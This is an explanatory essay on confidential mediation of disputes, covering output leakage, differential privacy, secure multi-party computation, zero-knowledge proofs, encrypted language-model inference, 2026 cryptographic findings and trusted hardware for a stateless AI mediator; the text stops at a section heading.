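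More capable inspectors may also make states more reluctant to accept inspection. A 2026 essay in War on the Rocks argues that better AI analysis makes it easier both to detect violations and to infer unrelated secrets from the same data. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) expresses hope that an AI system trusted by both sides could confirm complex facts without revealing them, but says this depends on the technology developing favourably.

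### What a check cannot reach

Warhead inspectors measure the object itself, with both sides watching, but a language model usually reads files that one party has chosen and could have altered. A commenter on *Auditor in a box* objected to relying on such files and suggested connecting the system directly to the data centre under inspection. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes something similar, using devices that record network traffic inside a data centre. The owner keeps the records and the verifier receives signed digital fingerprints of them, which would expose any later change. Companies could likewise share fingerprints of their accounts before a dispute begins, although a fingerprint can't show that a record was true when someone made it.

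Withheld evidence is a problem in some disputes but not in others. In the conflict example, a strong party that hides its proof at best breaks even. But a firm that wants to prove it cannot meet a wage demand has to show that it has no other money. It can easily produce one set of accounts, but the mediator would need access to the whole company to confirm that no second set exists. *Auditor in a box* suggests that a human auditor with broad access could return periodically to look for what the automated checks miss. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* predicts that interviews and whistleblower programmes will work well, and these could expose records that a party never submitted.

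Even complete and accurate files may not show who would win a war, which is the question that matters in a crisis. Inspectors can test whether an object contains enough uranium, but nobody has a comparable test for whether an army would win. Even after counting weapons and reading both sides' plans, the mediator would still have to forecast the outcome. If the parties distrusted that forecast, they would rely on their own.

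Resolve is even harder to check. Hörner and colleagues allow "strong" to mean politically resolute or stubborn as well as well armed, but the calculation with checking applies only if there is something to inspect. Records such as a union's strike fund or a firm's cash reserves partly show how much a fight would hurt that party, but a government's willingness to accept casualties does not appear in any record. Ministers who expect the mediator to read their minutes can make them sound defiant, and they may not know themselves how they will react to the first losses.

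Fearon found that leaders in a crisis mostly revise their view of an opponent's willingness to fight, not its strength. Willingness is harder to check, which limits how much checking could do to prevent wars. Confidential checks look more promising for strikes and commercial disputes, where more of the relevant secrets are in the accounts. They may also suit bargainers that are programs, since an inspector might be able to read their code.

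## What does a mediator reveal even if it never breaks a confidence?

Even if a mediator keeps every secret, each party can infer something about the other's limit from what the mediator recommends. Suppose a buyer will pay up to 100 and a seller will take no less than 80. Each tells the mediator its limit in confidence, and the mediator recommends the midpoint, 90. The buyer knows the rule and its own limit, so it can work out that the seller would have taken 80.

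Even when both sides shade their reports, one can work out the other's limit from the price. In the midpoint bidding game, a buyer with a value of 0.8 bids about 0.617. If the price is 0.567, the seller must have bid 0.517, and in that equilibrium only a seller with a value of 0.4 bids 0.517.

*Output leakage* is what a party can infer about the other's secrets from the result alone. The UN's *Handbook on Privacy-Preserving Computation Techniques* (2023) distinguishes this from leaks in the process, such as messages someone could read along the way. Securing the process does not prevent output leakage because, as *Optimal Accuracy-Privacy Trade-Off for Secure Multi-Party Computations* (2018) points out, no secure protocol can stop a participant from combining the public output with its own input.

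Two-party disputes are the worst case, because the other party's information isn't mixed with anyone else's. Baccarini, Blanton and Zou (2022), in *Understanding Information Disclosure from Secure Computation Output*, studied surveys that publish only an average salary. With two participants, each can calculate the other's salary exactly from the average and their own. With at least five other honest participants, the average removes less than 5% of the uncertainty about a person's salary.

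A mediator's process can reveal private information even if the mediator never repeats what it was told. Suppose an auctioneer asks one bidder whether it will pay a high price, and ends the auction if it says yes. A second bidder who is never asked can infer the first one's answer. The auctioneer could hide the answer by questioning the second bidder anyway, but would then learn something it didn't need to know. Gao and Tang (2025), in *Private From Whom?*, proved that for many rules, including first-price auctions, the auctioneer can't avoid this tradeoff without cryptography or an outside mediator. A mediator that always collects both reports before it responds can avoid revealing information to the parties through the process, but it learns everything in both reports.

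### What the two rivals learn

In the conflict example without checks, a strong party learns from a 70/30 recommendation that its rival is weak, and from a walk-out that its rival is strong. After a 50/50 recommendation, the chance that its rival is weak is 3/7.

In 5 cases out of 16, the strong party faces a weak rival and hears "70/30". In another 4, it faces a strong rival and sees the mediator walk out. Either outcome reveals the rival's type, so the strong party learns it with certainty in 9 of 16 cases, or 56.25%. When the mediator can check claims of strength, it never walks out and recommends 70/30 to only a quarter of pairs with one strong and one weak party, so the figure falls to 12.5%.

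| Arrangement | Chance of peace | Strong party learns rival's type | Weak party learns rival's type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct talks | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| Arbitrator, claims unchecked | 87.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Mediator, claims unchecked | 87.5% | 56.25% | 31.25% |
| Mediator, claims checked | 100% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

Hörner and colleagues show that the arbitrator's decisions always reveal both parties' types, but that this does not endanger peace because neither party can refuse the terms.

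A leak can hurt a party even after the dispute is over. Gao and Tang quote an earlier paper by Rothkopf and co-authors on why businesses guard their true costs. After a firm wins a construction contract, it must bargain with subcontractors and unions, who may have learned from the auction "precisely how much it can yield".

### The same rivals again

Leaks add up when the same parties return. Suppose a strong party and a weak one, whose strengths never change, bring a new dispute every year to the mediator that checks claims. Each year the mediator has a one-in-four chance of recommending a 70/30 split, which permanently reveals that the weak party is weak. The chance that the weak party has been exposed is 44% after two years, 76% after five and 94% after ten.

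In *Calibrated Mechanism Design*, Doval and Smolin (2025) studied a similar problem, in which a designer repeatedly applies one fixed rule to someone who doesn't know what the designer knows. In their example, a seller gives a product away when demand is low and charges 1.5 when demand is high. A buyer who doesn't know the level of demand is only just willing to take part once. The price then reveals the level of demand, and a buyer who was charged 1.5 never returns. Doval and Smolin proved that, with a single participant, the designer can achieve only what it could have achieved by disclosing some of its information at the start and then following a rule that ignores the rest.

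The designer in that result holds its own information rather than a rival's secret, but the result suggests a remedy for mediators. The mediator can make its random draw once and repeat the same recommendation in every later dispute, so the repeats reveal nothing new. The weak party that drew 30% in the first year then gets 30% every year. If the mediator updates the terms when a party's strength changes, the new terms may reveal the change.

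### Lying in order to learn

A party can also learn the other side's secret by sending false reports. Suppose the mediator announces no price and tells the buyer and seller only whether their limits leave room for a deal. A buyer who claims a limit of 50 learns whether the seller would take 50 or less, and can then try 25 or 75. If the seller's limit is a whole number from 0 to 100, seven tries are enough to find it.

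*McFIL* (Zinkus, Cao and Green, 2023) presents software that finds such sequences of false inputs using only a description of the rule. When the rule compares two numbers and outputs yes or no, about 32 runs are enough to recover a secret with more than four billion possible values, even if the cryptography is perfect. AI systems bargaining for their owners could use similar tools against rules too complicated for a person to probe by hand.

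A party loses nothing by probing if it can refuse any deal that results. To limit probing, a mediator could allow one session per dispute, charge for each session, or hold parties to their first report. But these limits also shut out honest parties whose circumstances have changed, and they don't stop a buyer from sending several front companies to the same seller, a danger Zinkus and colleagues raise when discussing colluding participants.

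A party may gain by lying even in a single session if it can use what it learns in the fight that follows. In a lawsuit, each side decides how much to spend on evidence partly by guessing how strong the other side is. Balzer and Schneider (2021), in *Managing a conflict*, found that under the scheme with the highest settlement rate, what a party learns from a failed settlement does not depend on its own report, so lying brings no extra information. The scheme also sends every kind of pair to a hearing some of the time, including two weak parties, because otherwise a hearing would show too clearly that someone was strong.

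### Refusing to take part

A party can reveal its type before the mediator has heard anything. Celik and Peters (2011) show in *Equilibrium Rejection of a Mechanism* that refusing to take part in a mechanism conveys information, which then changes how the parties behave without it.

In the conflict example without checks, a weak party expects 0.4375 from mediation and 0.175 from war, so it always wants a mediator. A strong party expects 0.525 either way. Refusing mediation therefore suggests that a party is strong, which makes those that agree look weaker. If half of all strong parties refused, only a third of the parties that agreed would be strong, which is too few for obfuscation to work.

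Balzer and Schneider (2022), in *Mechanism Design with Informational Punishment*, propose a threat that gets every party to accept mediation. Each party leaves a blurred version of its private information with, say, its lawyer, who releases it only if the other side refuses mediation. In equilibrium everyone takes part, so the information is never released. The threat works only if new information would change how the fight goes, as it would in a lawsuit. In the conflict example, each side's payoff from war depends only on the two sides' strengths, so the threat would have no effect. More simply, two companies can agree to mediation in a contract before either knows how strong its position in a dispute will be.

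### Forecasts

A neutral mediator might instead try to settle a disagreement about strength by telling both sides how likely each is to win. Suppose B would normally win one war in ten, but A thinks there is a 10% chance that B has a hidden weapon that would let it win half the time. If the mediator has seen B's secrets and announces that B would win half the time, A learns that the weapon exists. A would also learn this if the mediator only proposed terms based on the forecast. A can then break off the talks and search for the weapon or a defence against it. If B expects this, it will not show the weapon to the mediator.

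The forecaster could add randomness to its answer. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Inferentially-Private Private Information*, study how to release a useful signal while limiting what it reveals about a related secret. They cap how far the signal can shift an observer's odds between any two possible secrets. With a cap of a factor of three, the forecaster could announce "stronger than it looks" 75% of the time if B has the weapon and 25% if it does not.

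On hearing this announcement, A raises its estimate that the weapon exists from 10% to 25%, and its estimate that B would win from 14% to 20%. Terms that matched the new estimate of B's chances would give B 20% of the prize. But a B that has the weapon would win half the time, so it would rather fight unless war cost it at least 30% of the prize. The blurred forecast protects the secret of the weapon by hiding most of the weapon's value in the bargain. A looser cap makes the signal more useful. In some of the cases that Wang and colleagues calculated, a cap that allowed a factor of about 2.7 made the signal up to twice as useful as one that allowed no inference at all.

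B could safely allow an exact forecast if A had to accept the resulting terms before seeing the forecast, but the third party would then be an arbitrator rather than a mediator.

### Coarser terms

The mediator in a sale can reveal less by rounding the price. If it rounds to the nearest 10, a buyer with a limit of 100 who sees a price of 90 knows only that the seller's limit is between about 70 and 90. But a seller with a limit of 92 and a buyer with a limit of 97 miss a deal, because their midpoint of 94.5 rounds down to 90, which the seller won't take.

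A fixed price reveals still less. If the price is always 0.5, a buyer who gets the object learns only that the seller values it below 0.5. But a fixed price achieves only 75% of the possible gains, compared with 84% from midpoint bidding. If honesty must be each side's best choice whatever the other does, and the mediator may neither subsidise the trade nor force anyone into a loss, the best rule is always some fixed price. *Private Learning in Bilateral Trade* (Di Gregorio, Fusco and colleagues, 2026) traces this to a result from 1987.

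A mediator with its own money can hide the seller's limit without losing more trades than midpoint bidding does. It recommends a sale in the same cases, whenever the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 0.25. But it charges the buyer the average price that a buyer with that value would have paid under midpoint bidding, and it pays the seller the average that a seller with that value would have received. If the buyer's value is 0.8 and the seller's is 0.4, the buyer pays 0.525 and the seller receives 0.575. Each party's terms depend only on its own report, so the buyer learns only that the seller's value is at most 0.55. The mediator loses 0.05 on this sale, so it needs a cash reserve even though it breaks even on average. The scheme also fails if the two sides compare receipts.

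### Random noise and its limits

Random recommendations can also keep either rival in the conflict example from learning the other's type for certain. Suppose the mediator can check claims and always recommends a 60/40 split. If both parties are equally strong, it tosses a coin to decide who gets the larger share. In a mixed pair, it gives the larger share to the strong party 95% of the time.

A strong party offered 60% believes there is a 66% chance that its rival is weak, and would expect 0.58 from fighting. If it is offered 40%, it believes that chance is 9% and would expect 0.38 from fighting. Each offer is worth more than fighting, so it accepts either one and peace is still certain. But two equally strong parties now get unequal shares by luck, and one weak party in twenty gets more than its strong rival. The 40% offer also nearly reveals that the rival is strong, whereas the 50/50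 recommendation it replaces barely changed what a strong party believed.

*Differential privacy* sets a formal limit on such inferences. It requires that changing one person's data change the probability of any output by at most a chosen factor, usually close to 1. Each recommendation to A must then be about as likely when B is weak as when B is strong.

That requirement can make peace between two strong parties impossible. A strong party accepts half the prize only if it thinks the chance of a weak rival is at most 3/7. To lower its estimate from 1/2 to 3/7, the recommendation must be at least 4/3 times as likely when the rival is strong as when it is weak. An unequal split doesn't help, because the side with the smaller share needs even stronger evidence. So with any limit tighter than 4/3, two strong parties always fight, whatever rule the mediator uses.

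Differential privacy works better with many participants than with two. Kearns, Pai and colleagues (2015), in *Robust Mediators in Large Games*, designed mediators for settings such as traffic, where an app suggests routes to many drivers. Each driver's report has little effect on what the app tells the others, and the suggestions come closer to an exact equilibrium as the number of drivers grows. But in a two-party dispute, the sides often can't settle unless one side's secret affects the other's terms.

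Differential privacy can also protect a mediator's past clients. A program that learns the best fixed price from earlier deals might expose those clients, because changing one buyer and seller's values can move the price a long way. Di Gregorio and colleagues proved that no private method can reliably find a nearly best price for every possible pattern of values. But if the values are not too tightly bunched, privacy requires little extra data. Leaving out constants and logarithmic terms, getting within 0.01 of the best average gain takes about 10,000 past deals without privacy. It takes about 1,000 more under a strict limit of about 1.1 on the factor by which changing one deal can alter the probability of any result.

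## Can cryptography replace the trusted mediator?

A mediator whose recommendations reveal little still learns both sides' secrets. Its operator could sell them, a court could order the operator to disclose them, and an intruder could steal them. Since the 1980s, cryptographers have developed ways for parties to get the answer a trusted mediator would have given without telling anyone their secrets.

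### The millionaires' problem

In 1982 the computer scientist Andrew Yao asked how two millionaires could find out which of them is richer without revealing their wealth. If they trusted a friend, each could tell the friend a figure, and the friend would name the richer one. Yao showed that they can get the same answer without the friend, by exchanging messages. *Secure multi-party computation* extends this to other calculations and more people. The parties compute a joint result from their private inputs and reveal nothing beyond that result.

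Cryptographers judge such a protocol by comparing it with an ideal version of the trusted friend, who collects the inputs in private, announces the result and forgets the rest. The protocol is secure if no participant, even one that cheats, can learn or change more than it could with this ideal friend. A secure protocol is therefore at best as good as an honest mediator.

Suppose the two rivals of unknown strength want to know only whether both of them are strong. Yao's later method, *garbled circuits*, works like this:

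1. A makes up four random keys, which stand for "A strong", "A weak", "B strong" and "B weak".
2. A writes a table with one row for each combination of types. The row for two strong parties contains "yes" and the others contain "no". A locks each row with the two keys that match it, then shuffles the rows.
3. A sends B the table and the key for A's own type. The key is just a random number, so B cannot tell which type it stands for.
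4. B gets the key for its own type through *oblivious transfer*, a protocol that gives B one of the two keys without showing A which one B took.
5. B opens the only row that its two keys fit, and tells A the answer.

If B is weak, the answer is "no" whatever A's type is, so B learns nothing. If B is strong, it learns A's type from the answer, but it would also have learned this from an ideal mediator's answer. For larger calculations, the rows contain keys to further tables instead of answers.

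### Splitting a secret between servers

When more than two computers can take part, they can use *secret sharing*, which splits each secret into random-looking pieces called shares. The buyer who will pay up to 100 and the seller who will accept 80 each split their limit into three shares, which are numbers between 0 and 999. Each party chooses the first two at random and the third so that the last three digits of the total equal the limit. Each of three servers receives one share from each party and adds the two, again keeping only the last three digits.

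| | Server 1 | Server 2 | Server 3 | Total | Last three digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer's limit | 417 | 268 | 415 | 1,100 | 100 |
| Seller's limit | 733 | 904 | 443 | 2,080 | 80 |
| Server's sum | 150 | 172 | 858 | 1,180 | 180 |

The servers publish their sums, which combine to give 180, the total of the two limits. Half of that is the midpoint price of 90. Two servers that compared their shares before publishing would still know nothing about either limit, but all three together could recover both.

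Multiplication takes more work, because no server has enough information to multiply two shared numbers *x* and *y* by itself. One standard method uses random numbers *a* and *b* and their product, all of which the servers hold only as shares. The servers reveal *x* − *a* and *y* − *b*, which look random, and then use the identity

*xy* = (*x* − *a*)(*y* − *b*) + (*x* − *a*)*b* + (*y* − *b*)*a* + *ab*.

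Each term is either public, already shared, or a public number times a shared one, so every server can compute its share of the answer. Additions and multiplications on single bits are enough to build any calculation, including a check that the buyer's limit is above the seller's. But each round of multiplications requires the servers to exchange messages, which is a large part of why these protocols are slow.

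These examples assume that everyone follows the instructions. Cryptographers call participants *semi-honest* if they do this but also try to learn what they can from the messages they see. A *malicious* participant may do anything. Server 1 could report 170 instead of 150, for example, and the price would rise to 100 without anyone noticing. In the garbled table, A could write "yes" in every row.

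Protocols can defend against malicious participants, but they need more computation or communication and often tolerate fewer cheaters. In 1988 Ben-Or, Goldwasser and Wigderson proved that a group with private links can securely compute any function, without assuming that any mathematical problem is hard to solve, if fewer than half of its members pool what they see. If those members may also break the rules, they must make up less than a third of the group.

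### Proving a claim without showing the evidence

A participant can also prove that it followed the rules without revealing its secrets. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced such *zero-knowledge proofs* in the 1980s. In a common illustration, someone wants to convince a colour-blind friend that two balls, one red and one green, are different colours. The friend hides the balls, chooses whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether they were swapped. Someone who sees the colours always answers correctly, but someone who is guessing has only about a one-in-a-million chance of being right 20 times in a row. After 20 correct answers, the friend can be almost certain that the colours differ but still doesn't know which ball is red.

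A firm could similarly prove that its cash reserve is below some figure without disclosing the reserve. It would first publish a *commitment*, which hides its accounts but prevents it from changing them later. In a multi-party protocol, each party can commit to its input and then prove that every message it sends follows from that input.

### Conversation instead of a mediator

Game theorists asked separately whether players could replace a mediator by talking among themselves. Imre Bárány showed in 1992 that four or more players without private information can reproduce essentially any correlated equilibrium this way. Roughly, several players can confirm each piece of information, so the others can detect a single liar. Elchanan Ben-Porath extended the idea in 2003 to three or more players with private information, as long as they have a fallback equilibrium that is worse than the mediated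 outcome for every player, whatever that player's private information. The honest players can then punish a cheat by switching to the fallback.

Ittai Abraham, Danny Dolev, Rica Gonen and Joseph Halpern began a series of papers in 2006 that worked out how many players are needed to replace the mediator. They allowed for up to *k* players who collude for their own benefit and up to *t* more whose motives are unknown and might only be to cause trouble.

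| Number of players | What they need | Result | Minimum with one selfish cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| more than 3*k* + 3*t* | private conversation | exact | 4 |
| more than 2*k* + 3*t* | also known payoffs and a punishment for cheats | exact | 3 |
| more than 2*k* + 2*t* | private conversation and a way to address everyone at once | approximate | 3 |
| more than *k* + *t* | cryptography and public keys that everyone trusts | approximate | 2 |

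"Approximate" means a player might still gain a little by cheating. Abraham, Dolev and Halpern (2007) proved in *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* that three players cannot in general replace a mediator if their conversation must end within a fixed number of rounds. They also found lower limits on how long two players must talk.

Two rivals are therefore in the weakest position and need cryptography. *A Cryptographic Solution to a Game Theoretic Problem* (Dodis, Halevi and Rabin, 2000) gives a protocol for two players who have no private information. The protocol can be applied to the earlier game, in which each party yields or stands firm and a mediator picks one of three combinations at random.

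A writes down the three combinations, encrypts both halves of each, shuffles them and sends them to B. B picks one combination, scrambles the encryption so that A cannot recognise it, adds a secret random number to B's own half and sends it back. A decrypts both halves. The first is A's instruction, and the second is a meaningless number that A returns to B. B subtracts its secret number to get its own instruction. The choice is random as long as at least one of them behaves honestly, and neither learns what the other has to do.

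A could read its instruction and refuse to send B the last number. B would then stand firm, and the best A could do is yield and get 1. If A carries on, it expects 2.5 if told to yield and 5 if told to stand firm, so it has no reason to refuse.

The same threat works less well between the rivals of unknown strength. If a broken protocol leads to war, a strong party expects 0.525, the same as it expected from mediation. It loses nothing by breaking the protocol, and Ben-Porath's condition would fail even with more players.

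*Rational Secure Computation and Ideal Mechanism Design* (Izmalkov, Lepinski and Micali, 2005) describes how players in one room can compute the result without computers, using envelopes and a ballot box that shuffles them. Everyone can see if someone breaks the procedure, and the players cannot pass secret signals through their messages. This might appeal to two delegations that distrust each other's electronics, though handling the envelopes would be laborious for all but small calculations.

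### Learning the answer and quitting

Two parties face a further problem because one usually learns the result first and can then quit, leaving the other unable to finish alone. In a large group, an honest majority can finish without a member who quits.

Replacing the mediator with cryptography is difficult even for a coin toss. In Fey and Ramsay's open conversation, both sides announced random numbers at the same moment, and the sum determined the settlement. Over a network, whoever announces second could choose a number that produces the settlement it wants. The parties can prevent this by exchanging cryptographic commitments to their numbers before revealing them. But the party that reveals last already knows the result, and can claim that its connection failed if it dislikes that result.

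Richard Cleve proved in 1986 that two parties cannot fully remove this advantage. In any coin-tossing protocol with *r* rounds, one side can shift the odds by an amount at least proportional to 1/*r*. Making that shift ten times smaller therefore takes at least about ten times as many rounds.

*Complete Fairness in Secure Two-Party Computation* (Gordon, Hazay, Katz and Lindell, 2008) showed that two parties can compute some functions without this weakness, so that either both learn the result or neither gains by quitting. These include the millionaires' problem, if the list of possible amounts is short enough. But the best rule for the two rivals requires a random draw, so Cleve's limit applies to it.

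In that example, a weak party that saw a recommendation of 30% would be tempted to blame a network failure and try again for 50%. Two strong parties that drew a walk-out would both want to try again. The parties could remove these temptations by treating any interrupted session as a walk-out. The weak party would then accept 30%, because it gets nothing from fighting a strong rival, and a strong party that saw "50/50" would expect 0.5 whether it settled or fought. But a real network failure could then start a war, and two strong parties would have the same reason to ignore the rule as they had to ignore a mediator's departure.

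Companies have better ways to deal with a party that quits before the calculation is finished. Each company could leave a deposit with a bank and lose it if it quits. Or a contract could name an outsider to finish the calculation from the parties' sealed inputs if one of them stops. The outsider would usually have nothing to do and would learn nothing.

### Problems that remain

A secure protocol computes the right answer from whatever the parties enter. If a weak party enters "strong", the protocol treats it as strong, just as a trusted mediator would. The parties still need a rule that makes honesty worthwhile, and for the two rivals the best such rule still leads to war 12.5% of the time. Zero-knowledge proofs help only with verifiable information. A firm can prove that its reserve matches accounts an auditor has signed, but not that the auditor saw every account.

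Encryption also doesn't prevent output leakage, since the parties learn the result by design. It can't make anyone carry out a settlement either. Companies can be sued for breaking a contract, but a state that dislikes the terms can ignore them.

Cryptography does remove the worry that the owner of a published mediation program could tamper with the rule or the random draw. If the parties run the protocol themselves, it has no owner, and either side can refuse to take part in a second draw.

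### From sugar beets to negotiations over many issues

The best-known commercial use of secure multiparty computation was an auction in Denmark in January 2008, described in *Secure Multiparty Computation Goes Live* (Bogetoft, Christensen et al., 2009). Farmers with contracts to grow sugar beet for Danisco, the country's only sugar processor, wanted to trade those contracts with each other. They did not want Danisco to run the auction because their bids would have shown how profitable their farms were, and Danisco could have used that in later contract talks. Hiring a consultancy to run it would have been expensive.

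Danisco, the growers' association and the research project that had built the system ran the auction together. Each of the roughly 1,200 participating farmers stated how much they would buy or sell at different prices, and the software split these bids into encrypted shares. The servers took about 30 minutes to find the price at which supply matched demand, and rights to about 25,000 tonnes of production changed hands.

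The farmers still had to trust that no two of the three server operators would pool their shares, which was plausible because Danisco and the growers had opposing interests. The auction was also an easy case because it needed only additions and comparisons, and with so many bidders the final price revealed little about any one of them.

Bargaining over a whole contract requires more computation. *Scalability Evaluation of Secure Computations for Multi-Issue Negotiation* (Sakuma, Kawachi and Okuhara, 2025) examines how well secure computation scales to such negotiations. Suppose a contract has ten issues with five options each. If the parties value each issue separately and want the largest total gain, the protocol can take the issues one at a time and score only 50 options. If the value of one term depends on the others, the protocol has to consider whole packages, and there are almost 9.8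 million of them. An ordinary program could skip the unpromising ones, but in a secure protocol the choice of which to skip could reveal what the parties want.

Protocols that divide the work between servers generally depend on some of those servers not colluding, as the Danish auction did. Two companies may be able to find a third organisation that neither controls to run a server, but two hostile states may not. If the states run all the servers themselves, the protocol reduces to the two-party case.

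### Running a language model on encrypted data

A protocol that applies a fixed rule to a few numbers takes little computation, but a language model performs billions of calculations for every *token*, the word or word fragment it reads or writes at each step. With *fully homomorphic encryption*, a computer can perform these calculations on encrypted data and return an encrypted answer without decrypting the data.

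Computing on encrypted text is getting faster. In September 2026, *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reported that Llama-3-8B, a small model from 2024, took 366 seconds to process 128 encrypted tokens on one Nvidia H100 chip. Two months later, *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cut the time for an input of that length to 94.5 seconds on one such chip and 25.3 seconds on eight. But 128 tokens is only about 100 words, and these times cover only reading the input.

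Writing is slower. *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) took just under 100 seconds to generate each token with the same model. A 300-word proposal is about 400 tokens, so writing one would take about 11 hours, plus time for any reasoning beforehand.

Secret sharing is no faster. According to *From Models to Services* (2026), the PUMA system took about five minutes per token for a model with 7 billion parameters, using three servers that all had to follow the protocol. For a model with 70 billion parameters, *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (2026) projects between about two minutes and several hours per token, compared with tens of milliseconds without encryption. The computers would also have to exchange 18 to 58 gigabytes per token. By contrast, *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) cites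 benchmarks in which sealed hardware slowed ordinary computation by less than 7%.

Most of these systems also solve an easier problem than mediation. In the homomorphic systems, one customer encrypts a question and keeps the only key. If two rivals used the same model, whoever held the key could decrypt the other's secrets. To prevent this, they would have to split the key and decrypt the answer together, which brings back the risk that one side learns the answer and quits. Fan and colleagues also assume that the server runs the protocol as instructed, which a rival's server might not do.

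Keeping the language model out of the encrypted part would require less computation. Each side could use its own AI system to score possible deals from its files, and a small protocol could then use the scores to choose a deal. Shumailov and colleagues suggest a related division of labour, in which a trusted model handles the work too complicated for cryptography and prepares a simpler calculation for the cryptographic part.

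But the parties would have to list the possible deals in advance. In Yang and Nyarko's experiment, the mediator read interviews with both sides and drafted terms that neither had put in the original deal. Two AI systems that each saw only one side's files could not combine the two sides' information in that way.

### Secrets that outlast the encryption

Secret sharing can protect data without assuming that any mathematical problem is hard, as long as not too many servers collude. When two parties work alone, a protocol can protect one side's secrets unconditionally, but protecting the other side's generally depends on a problem that nobody yet knows how to solve efficiently. AI systems have recently become good at solving such problems.

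Anthropic (2026) disclosed in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026 that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the affected methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new US standards for *post-quantum* cryptography, which is meant to resist future quantum computers.

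Valsorda's *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026) infers from US government guidance that the problem probably concerns 256-bit elliptic curves, which are widely used to set up secure connections. SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) also concludes that some elliptic curves are no longer strong enough. If they are right, many of the protocols that might replace a mediator could have the same weakness.

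| Method | What it often relies on | Possible effect of the 2026 findings |
|---|---|---|
| Secret sharing between servers | too few servers colluding, and encrypted links | an eavesdropper could read recorded shares |
| Garbled circuits | oblivious transfer based on elliptic curves | one side could work out the other's inputs from an old session |
| Short zero-knowledge proofs | *pairings*, a technique based on elliptic curves | a cheat could forge new proofs, though old ones would generally still hide their secrets |
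| Homomorphic encryption | structured lattices | none in practice so far |

On 30 November, Anthropic published a separate quantum attack on some structured lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions with extra patterns that make encryption faster. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, responded on 3 December that it remained confident in its post-quantum standards and urged organisations to adopt them faster. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, points out that this assurance appears to cover only the published lattice research, not the undisclosed findings.

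The lattice attack is far from practical. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by CIRG, a group of cryptographers, estimates that the attack would need far more than 2<sup>1000</sup> quantum operations to break the smallest version of the standards.

That estimate does not carry over directly to homomorphic encryption, which needs its own. The attack improves most on older methods when the lattice's degree, a measure of its structure, is very large. The standards use degrees of 256 to 1,024, according to *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026), while the homomorphic encryption benchmark by You and colleagues uses 65,536. This difference doesn't show that homomorphic encryption is in danger.

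Designers can replace weakened elliptic curves with post-quantum methods, and CIRG recommends combining schemes based on different mathematics, so an attacker must break more than one. But an upgrade cannot protect past sessions. SMBlog describes attackers who record encrypted traffic now to decrypt it decades later, and notes that the US National Security Agency has secrets it wants to keep for 75 years or more.

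In a two-party protocol, the rival doesn't need to intercept the messages, because it received them as a participant. Suppose a weak B kept the garbled table from the earlier example and later broke the oblivious transfer. B would then have the "B strong" key as well as its own, so it could open a second row and learn whether A had been strong.

In a two-party protocol, a rival can record the encrypted messages and might decrypt them later. This may not matter for a company's price limit in last year's contract, but a weapon's design or a spy's identity can stay sensitive for decades. For such secrets, a human mediator who takes no notes has an advantage, because the rival has no recording to decrypt.

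## Can a language model sealed in secure hardware act as the mediator?

A computer could offer the same confidentiality as the mediator who takes no notes if it kept nothing after a session and both sides could confirm this. In January 2025, Shumailov and colleagues at Google proposed giving this role to a language model, in an arrangement they call a *trusted capable model environment*.

The parties first agree on a model, a prompt, the inputs each may enter and the answers the model may give. For the millionaires' problem, the prompt tells the model to answer "first" if A's wealth is greater than B's and "second" otherwise. The system accepts only whole numbers as inputs and blocks any output except those two words.

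The model must also be *stateless*, retaining nothing from a session, so that it cannot leak a secret later or treat a party differently because of an earlier dispute. The parties need a way to confirm that the system is using the agreed model, prompt and limits. The model also has to be good enough at the task for both parties to accept its answers.

Shumailov and colleagues expect secure multi-party computation to be more efficient for small calculations. They intend their proposal for questions that nobody can write as a formula. For example, research groups could each submit a list of current projects and learn only whether they are competing.

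Language models can be a poor choice for exact tasks. Shumailov and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small model from 2024, to check 1,000 random coloured networks for linked points of the same colour. It was right only 35% of the time, though it wrote correct code for the check more often than that. Current models are much more capable, but an ordinary program is still simpler for such work. For example, the best rule for the two rivals of unknown strength consists of a short table and a random draw. A language model is more useful for reading evidence or drafting terms.

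In *AIs as Trusted Third Parties*, the security expert Bruce Schneier sees two advantages over a human mediator, since the parties could audit how the model works and erase it afterwards. They could also test it in their own laboratories first. In March 2025 he still considered the idea mostly science fiction. One of his readers asked how anyone would know that the model had been deleted.

### How sealed hardware proves what it is running

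A *trusted execution environment* is a sealed area of a processor meant to hide data and code even from the machine's owner. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes the version made by the chip company AMD. The processor encrypts the sealed program's memory with a key that the owner's software never receives, and detects any attempt by that software to alter the contents.

Two parties could use such a machine as follows:

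1. Both read the mediation program and compute its *fingerprint*, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single byte.
2. The host, the company that runs the machine, loads the program. A security processor on the chip computes the fingerprint of what the host actually loaded.
3. Each party sends a new random number. The chip produces a report that covers this number, the fingerprint and an encryption key created by the program. It signs the report with a key derived from secrets that AMD built into that chip.
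4. Each party checks the signature against AMD's certificates and compares the fingerprint with its own. The random number shows that the report is not an old copy.
5. Each party uses the program's encryption key to open a private connection and send its secrets.

The signed report is called an *attestation*. It identifies the program but does not show that the program is fair or free of errors. It covers only what the host loaded at the start, so the program must check anything it loads later, including the language model.

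The host can still switch off the machine or hold back messages. A host that favoured A could deliver A's recommendation first and, if A disliked the terms, block B's and blame a network failure. The parties therefore need a neutral host, or a rule that treats an interrupted session as a walk-out.

When the same parties return, a mediator can avoid revealing more each time by repeating its first recommendation. A stateless program keeps no record of that recommendation, so it would make a new random draw. To avoid this, it could give both parties an encrypted copy of the first recommendation, which only the same program could open in a later dispute.

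### Secrets in the answers

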